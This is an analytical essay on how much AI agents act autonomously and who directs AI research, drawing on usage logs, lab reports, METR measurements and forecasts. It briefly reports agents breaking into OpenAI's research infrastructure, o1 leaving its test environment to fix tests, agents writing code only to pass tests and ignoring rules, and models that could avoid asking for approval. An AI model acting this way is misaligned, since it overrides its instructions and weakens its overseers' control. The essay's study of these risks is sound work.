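By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. This share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one prompt. If interruptions were independent, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in about 31% of four-turn sessions, compared with 19% for a new user. Experienced users had apparently switched from approving actions in advance to watching for problems.

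Gwern's economic argument predicts the first of these changes, since approval slows the work. The second doesn't fit his expectation that overseers become inattentive, at least among people who use an agent this much. But stepping in afterwards works only if someone can undo the damage. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file but can't unsend an email. In a sample of 998,481 actions that Claude took through the API, Anthropic judged 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible.

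About 73% of the actions in that sample appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anyone relying on approval to catch serious mistakes would want more involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones. The share is probably lower for complex tasks because they can have hundreds of steps, and few people will answer hundreds of requests for permission.

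Most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest turns quickly got longer. In October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, before falling somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. At Anthropic itself, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled.

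Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation. Turing's choice machines stopped at points specified in their tables of instructions, whereas Claude's stopping points depend largely on what training has taught it to treat as uncertain. This kind of oversight therefore depends on the model's judgment about when to ask, and a model with a goal of its own could avoid asking whenever the answer was likely to be no.

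### Agents that find their own work

Some agents now start work without being asked. Devin, a coding agent made by the software company Cognition, can follow a team's chat channel and take up a problem, or monitor running software and investigate a sudden spike in activity. Cognition's Silas Alberti expects 90% of agent sessions to start this way within a year or two, according to *Working at the frontier*, a customer story published by Anthropic. Cognition sells such agents and Anthropic is its supplier, so the forecast is partly advertising.

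Even if Alberti is right, such an agent still works toward an assigned goal. The customer wants reliable software and has given Devin a standing instruction to help provide it. This instruction may be months old, and it is broader than the specific requests it replaces, so it leaves more planning to the agent. People may also forget to update it when their needs change.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

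A more extreme case came in August 2026, when dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to rewrite a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Lean needs every step in full, including the ones that mathematicians skip as obvious, and people expected the rewriting to take years.

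According to Anthropic, the project began when one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The work then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators had designed at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, says the platform keeps a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, so people and agents can work on different branches at once.

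Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. During the run, Peng occasionally gave instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents decided which intermediate theorems they needed, wrote the proofs and reviewed one another's statements. On the last morning, one agent calculated a case that another had only argued about, and discovered that a lemma the other had approved was false.

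Nobody could have approved every step, because the finished proof has about 13 million lines and would take a person nearly two working years to read at one line a second. Instead, Lean checked every proof. The team then recompiled the whole collection outside the platform, and an independent tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement. A person who wants to rely on the result has to understand one line and trust the checking programs.

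Lean checks only correctness, though. Claude judged the proof not readable as mathematics, in an assessment that Anthropic reproduces. Roughly two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another proof file word for word. A mathematician might also have wanted the proof to be clear and reusable, but Lean could not reject a proof for being repetitive.

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running on Claude Fable 5.2. They finished in 28.7 hours, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). People gave the agents much more material to start with, including 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and then hardly intervened.

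| Decision | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Which theorem to prove | People | People |
| Which intermediate results to aim for | Agents | People chose 59, and agents added smaller ones |
| How to share the work | People chose Prove2Me | The lead agent built its own system |
| What to work on next | Agents, with occasional instructions from Peng | The lead agent, and increasingly its helpers |
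| Whether a proof is correct | Lean | Lean |

The lead agent made decisions that a manager would normally make. After 27 minutes, it postponed 47 of the 60 statements it had to prove and put nearly all the agents on ten easier ones. Near the end, it assigned about 750 agents to the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a part of the proof that one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. They split the theorem into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it. The agents were persistent on a large scale, but people had chosen the overall theorem and provided a set number of agents to prove it.

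The goal of formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was unusually easy to state, because Wiles had already found a proof and Lean could check whether the formalisation succeeded. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what computer formalisation can now do. Most requests are harder to specify. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an engineer who asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. More than 1,000 subagents worked on it for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. A good operating system can't be defined in one line, so the agents presumably settled many questions about what to build as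 well as how to build it.

### Checking the statement of the problem

Many theorems are harder to state than Fermat's. One example is the theorem that mathematicians' list of finite simple groups is complete. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and all of them must be formally defined to state the theorem. If one definition were wrong, the computer could correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. This is a practical concern at Axiom Math, a start-up whose AI writes proofs in Lean. As Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains, researchers give its prover a problem in ordinary language, and the prover translates it into Lean before looking for a proof. A person who doesn't check the translation has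 approved only the English version of the problem, which may differ from the Lean version the prover works on.

### Whether review limits output

In most software work, no program can confirm that the result is what the customer needs, so people still review much of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from one company on how much this limits output. Employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, and Anthropic produced more code per person, despite the need for review. By August, however, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, so an employee who did nothing but supervise would have had ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the agents produce.

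Besides reviewing, developers have to decide which features to build, test them together and find out whether anyone wants them. The finding therefore doesn't show how much of their attention goes to approval and how much to deciding what is worth making.

### What the logs leave out

We can't tell from a logged approval whether the reviewer studied the change or only wanted the agent to continue. The typical Claude Code session has four turns of about 2,400 words each, which would take 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This may be a sensible use of their time, but their approval then depends on what the tools show them.

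The main usage studies also come from companies that sell the systems. Anthropic benefits if customers believe that agents are both capable and well supervised, and outsiders can't check the findings against the private conversations. Claude did much of the classifying, including rating its own autonomy. Some errors may work against the company. A customer's staff may review work after it leaves the API, where Anthropic can't see them, so the logs could understate human involvement. But the study of planning and execution left out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and probably get the least supervision.

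Even with these gaps, the comparison with computers holds up well on who sets the purpose. People chose the task or wrote the standing instruction in practically every case these sources describe, including those where agents worked for days. The comparison is weaker on who approves each step. People are ceasing to require step-by-step approval as they gain experience with agents, and they never approved each step taken by rendering software or factory robots either. But those systems follow steps that programmers wrote and tested beforehand, whereas Claude chooses most of its steps during the job. Unapproved steps are therefore riskier in an agent, even when a person sets its purpose.

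The logs contain almost no evidence of goals that users did not supply. A system that cut a building's electricity bill by the requested 15% and kept the rest of the savings for itself could leave the same record of requests and approvals as an honest one. The logs also don't show how carefully reviewers read the changes they approve. Companies could at least measure this by planting known faults in agents' work. If they planted ten faults among 100 changes, a careful reviewer might catch nine and a hurried one might catch two.

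## Who directs the work of building AI

An intelligence explosion would start in AI laboratories, because handing part of their research to AI agents may bring better AI sooner, while handing over a shop's accounts does not. The human share of AI development is therefore the most direct evidence about the form an explosion is taking. If people still direct the research while machines do most of the labour, progress can reach at least its current speed without an AI agent that acts independently of people.

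In 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of the experimental work, but people still made nearly all the larger decisions. Suppose a researcher suspects that models would learn faster if they saw easy problems before hard ones. The experimental work includes writing code that sorts the problems by difficulty, launching the training runs, and watching for crashes. The larger decisions include whether to pick this idea over fifty others and whether to use the method on the company's next big model.

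### Writing the code

By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% most recently, with human developers reviewing the results.

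These percentages measure who wrote the code, but they show little about who decided what the programs should do. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, measured human involvement separately in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released with its Argon model in October. iXBT explains the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The laboratory counted pull requests, which are proposed batches of changes to a program. In April, engineers handed 7.5% of them entirely to an agent. By September the share was 11.9%, so about 88% still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Yet AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code.

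The two figures are compatible. An engineer might ask an agent to write a program that loads training data, read the result, and tell the agent to handle missing files differently. AI would have written every line, but the change would presumably count among the 88%.

People at Google DeepMind help to produce 88% of code changes and check every change before release, including the 12% that agents produce alone. Engineers also chose which jobs to hand over, so a person set the purpose even when an agent did all the work. These figures don't measure how broad the instructions were or how closely anyone read the code.

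The trend is hard to project from two observations. If the share of fully delegated changes keeps rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, it will take more than three and a half years to reach half. If it instead keeps growing by the same proportion every five months, it will take about 16 months.

Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This doesn't make their research eight times faster. Some of the extra code may be longer than it needs to be, or serve projects that nobody would have bothered with before. Coding is also only part of the job, and by Amdahl's law, making half of a job eight times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster.

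A controlled experiment would be a better measure, but it has become hard to run. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to compare developers' work with and without AI. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who stayed probably gained the least from AI, so the study likely underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

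### Running the experiments

OpenAI has published the most detail about what happens after someone writes the code. Until June 2026, its agents spent fewer total hours on research than its people did. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although the available computing power had grown a lot too. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them.

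In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how often agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for some broader categories of work:

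| Work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents were more than twice as successful at watching a training run as at starting one. Watching a run mostly involves noticing departures from an existing plan, while starting one requires choosing many settings, and a bad choice may not show up for hours.

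In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. TechRadar also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The agents are nevertheless valuable to the people who supervise them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

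All these figures measure success against the researcher's request, so they can't show whether the request was worth making. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the analysis left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. If agents' failures are harder to recognise than their successes, the true success rates are lower than reported.

### How long a task AI can finish

A company's success rates depend on what its researchers happen to ask for. METR gives different models the same set of tasks and calculates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

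1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, it has to rely on experts' estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
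3. A program fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One curve of this kind is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and *k* equal to 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These are averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

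The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its earlier set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

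A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR writes the assignment and defines success for every model it tests, so a horizon could rise from an hour to a year without any model ever choosing a purpose. A longer horizon does affect how often people approve the work, because a laboratory that can trust an agent only with one-hour tasks has to look at the work after each of them, while one that can trust it with a 27-hour task may look only at the end.

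Work inside a laboratory is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Ramez Naam, the software engineer who described Intel's loop of chips and design tools, emphasizes this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that horizons in internal data from OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those in METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks without help in the same autumn that METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

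Some of that gap comes from how the two organisations count hours. METR's professionals are new to each task. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might need three hours for a job that would take a newcomer ten, so the same job would count as shorter at OpenAI. 27 hours is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a researcher's own work an agent can take over, but this doesn't undermine the finding that models are improving fast on tasks of a fixed kind.

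### Choosing the questions

METR also gave models work with no automatic test of success. When the task was to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of programming problems because a computer can check each answer within seconds. A laboratory may need a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, so training on such choices is slower. Models are improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level.

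A more realistic test gave agents a whole research project. Its organisers found two unpublished papers on AI and asked the authors for their main research questions. They gave each question to an agent, along with six days, computing power and a $3,000 budget for AI use. The authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without human involvement. But they struggled to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of computing, or to recognise when an approach had failed.

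In the logs described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When AI reviewing tools found serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Neither agent spent even half of its budget, and one declared the project finished seven hours early.

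The agents also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. A system with its own research agenda might break such rules, but it would hardly leave money and time unused. The agents' behaviour looks more like the uneven persistence that Everitt and colleagues found in models stacking blocks.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models than the ones in this study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, have appeared since. But the results fit what the laboratories report. According to iXBT's account of the Google report, people are still crucial for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out what has gone wrong in training.

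OpenAI used a classification by the research group Epoch AI to divide its agents' work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output, which OpenAI measured by the amount of text. This measure understates the importance of planning. "Try the easy problems first" is five words, but the code to carry it out might be five thousand lines, so an agent could make many of the decisions while producing very little planning text.

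The amount of text also doesn't show where an idea came from. Suppose an agent suggests ten experiments and a researcher picks two. The researcher made the choice, but the agent determined the options, and an eleventh experiment might have been better. Drexler would count this as human direction, since he expects AI services to supply excellent options. But the researcher is directing the work only as long as they can think of an eleventh option or tell when all ten are bad. It would be worth measuring how often researchers do either.

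### Deciding what to train

OpenAI says in its September report that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. A company has good reasons to say this whether or not it is true, but OpenAI's decisions that summer are some evidence that it is.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 7 August, the company restricted where its Astra model could run because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. A rise in other models' share made up about 85% of the decline, so researchers had mostly moved the chips to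 different work.

People could therefore still stop the training of a particular model, and they decided what to do with the spare chips. But they stepped in only after agents had done something nobody at the company wanted. The report doesn't explain what the agents were trying to achieve. The break-in is clear evidence that OpenAI's staff had not approved every step, but it isn't by itself evidence of a separate agent. An agent may break into a system to finish its assignment, as OpenAI's o1 did when it left its test environment to repair broken tests.

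Google's leaders describe a closer partnership. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were helping to create their successors and that developers and the model worked "hand in hand". Vihan Jain, who leads the laboratory's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the team refining a model after its initial training had begun to ask for a quota of Argon use instead of raw chips. In Jain's example, people still request and grant the resources.

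There is least evidence about how these decisions get made. Executives decide what to train partly using summaries and analyses, and agents now succeed at more than half of OpenAI's tasks of each kind. If an agent wrote the comparison between two candidate models, the executives would make the final choice but would depend on the comparison being honest. Neither OpenAI's figures nor Google's show how often executives check such comparisons against the raw results.

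### Whether the research is getting faster

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, and the laboratories disagree on whether this has happened. A heading in Google DeepMind's report reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" means the whole process, from an idea to a better model, rather than a single step such as coding.

The finding is based partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and partly on an index that combines 92 tests of the laboratory's models. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, which is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

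About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different account. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts could be accurate. The report's result was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a real speed-up of 30% or more, and its figures stop in early autumn. Each account also suits its purpose. A safety report that rates the risk from automated research as low for now would be harder to defend if research had clearly accelerated, while an executive presenting new models has good reason to say that progress is speeding up.

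The best outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and development concerns Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent about 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR compared how fast an index of test scores rose before and after October 2025, then estimated how much of the difference came from AI.

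| What changed | Increase |
|---|---|
| Growth of Google DeepMind's index since April 2026 | 1.3 times, not significant |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Code shipped per Anthropic engineer | 8 times |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

Allowing for other sources of error, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate for Google falls at the bottom of that range, so the two laboratories may differ less than their headline figures do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 times its earlier speed, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

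METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence. The figure came from informal polls on the company's chat system, which employees answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The index is also limited because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 1.3 times the one METR used for comparison, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

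Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, but they would be worse off relying on Anthropic's alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

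The acceleration is harder to see without the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Public research doesn't yet show the effect either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at long-running records, such as the fastest way to train a small language model. AI had contributed to two of these series by August, but neither had clearly sped up. METR found this puzzling, given how well AI had done on individual optimisation problems. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, still shortened its forecasts in November, and gave as its main reason an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

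Human researchers at Anthropic were still in control while the pace of research doubled. Most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is good evidence for the view that AI will work at human direction, as computers do, but it covers only a doubling in speed. That is well short of an explosion, since ten years of progress would still take five at a constant twofold speed.

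An explosion would require the factor to keep rising, and human judgment might then become the slowest part of the work. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted that analysis, so the public can't check whether METR considered human direction as a possible obstacle.

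## What researchers and forecasters expect

Anthropic's researchers stayed in control while their work sped up twofold, but no laboratory has yet worked at ten or a hundred times its old pace, so we have only forecasts of what would happen at those speeds. Most of these forecasts are about when AI will be able to do a certain kind of work. Forecasters often don't address whose purposes the work would serve.

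### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that does AI research, and interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Of all the interviewees, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits.

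The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field and colleagues asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would release such AI or keep it to themselves, and what the risks were. They also asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI crosses them.

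Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and speeds up researchers, though human oversight still limits the pace. Then it handles parts of a project alone while people still set the high-level direction. Finally, it carries out whole research cycles by itself. One professor expected people to be the bottleneck by then and said companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

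The path is much more informative about approval than about direction, because a company could still choose the aim of research that its AI carried out alone.

Participants from frontier companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. If so, people will keep choosing the experiments for some time. They would keep that job because they are better at it, and could lose it once AI is as good.

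Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they did not necessarily all expect separate agents. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster research would make every other AI risk worse. Six people worried about concentration of power, including one who feared that the first company to automate its research might gain permanent control over the future of AI. That fear makes sense only if the AI does what its owners want, as it would under the computer view.

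Field and colleagues sometimes asked about a treaty under which AIs could not copy or improve themselves autonomously. A declaration from a meeting of scientists in Beijing includes a similar rule requiring explicit human approval. Participants disagreed about red lines in general. One researcher at a frontier company thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and others noted that self-improvement is hard to define, since even ordinary compiler optimisation might count. Several preferred requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does.

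The wording of the questions limits what the answers can show. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a process that, past a certain point, "no longer requires human intervention". The imaginary laboratory whose staff spend a week directing each research cycle would not meet this definition, even though it completes 34 doublings in a year, because it still needs its staff. Participants who expected an outcome like the laboratory's had no obvious way to say so.

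The sample is also small and not random. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be consistent with about 61% to 91% of researchers sharing the worry. Worried researchers may also be more willing to discuss the subject for an hour. If 100 of the 182 invited researchers were worried, and 20 of them agreed to talk along with five of the other 82, then 80% of the interviewees would be worried but only 55% of those invited. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages.

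### Scoring the predictions of 2012

The argument between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky about tools and agents is old enough to check against events. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a post written 11 years later, asked readers to make that check. When it was published, chatbots could discuss almost anything but did very little on their own.

One reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern's later prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides were fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but was hardly agentic. The lack of agency surprised this reader, who had assumed that so much general ability would require it.

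Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that most people in 2017 expected general AI to come from agents that started from nothing and trained on harder and harder tasks. He says in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written discussion with the investor Michael Burry and others, that those agents became superhuman at particular games but never became general. Models that learned to predict huge collections of data did become general, and developers then built agents on top of them.

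Karnofsky was right that a very general system could exist as a tool, and that the tool would come first, but he was wrong to treat it as the default picture for long. In 2023 one sceptical reader said they would admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people. That was settled within three years, as Claude agents have now worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days with only occasional instructions.

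| Prediction | In 2023 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI can exist as a tool (Karnofsky) | Right | Right |
| Tools are the default picture of general AI (Karnofsky) | Looked right | Wrong for programming and much AI research, still partly right for chatbots |
| AI that understands what its user wants is a hard part of the problem (Yudkowsky) | Easier than expected | Easier than expected |
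| Agents will win because they are worth more (Gwern) | Starting to come true | Largely right in programming |
| Advanced AI will have goals its users did not give it | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The third row comes from an example one of the readers discussed. In 2017 Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, described how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron without flooding the room or resisting being switched off. The reader pointed out that ChatGPT normally interprets requests with a good deal of common sense, and expected a robot running on a similar model to fill the cauldron and stop if asked.

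This counts against the older arguments, many of which relied on an AI taking its instructions too literally. But an AI can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Vaid's agents had explicit instructions not to write code just to pass the tests, and many did so anyway. The reader also accepted that deception and power-seeking remained valid concerns. The spread of agents since 2023 improves Gwern's score on approval but doesn't change the last row, because nearly all of these agents are working on something a person asked for.

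### An AI that replaces the researchers

The most dramatic current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their definition of a superhuman AI researcher is roughly that a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the best human researchers in the world with no AI. This is a choice between two extremes, and a real company could have both. Suppose the best human team would make one unit of progress a month without AI, the AIs would make three by themselves, and the AIs would make four with people directing them. The AIs meet the definition, but the company would lose a quarter of its progress by firing everyone.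 The forecast could therefore come true while people were still useful. (In chess, people stopped being useful some years after the programs overtook them.)

The date comes from several calculations. Extending the recent trend in "research taste" (roughly, skill at choosing experiments) gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and doing the same with Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. The group's own, more elaborate model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the present speed-up.

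The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the calculations rest on data from one company, and METR's estimate of the speed-up there was the biggest single influence on the forecast. That estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong and say they reached no strong conclusions.

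If AI acquires better research taste than people, human approval of individual experiments will add very little. But taste is a skill for reaching a result, and AI could still use it to reach results that people choose, just as an architect with better taste than the client can design the house the client asked for.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to have the wrong goals. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make its goals match what people intend, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would be extremely dangerous. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, saying that without a substantial slowdown people will probably lose control, with misaligned AIs "running the show in a couple years". These claims need arguments beyond the trend lines,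 which support the 2027 date but contain no information about goals, so a reader could accept the date and still doubt that AIs will be misaligned or take control.

### Solving problems without choosing them

Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

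The main argument is an analogy with mathematics. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. On this view, the ability should matter even less in AI research, where laboratories mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas could achieve a lot there.

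If Patel is right, the computer view is more plausible, since research could become very fast while people supplied the questions. But the questions have to be in a form that AI can work on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel suggests measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

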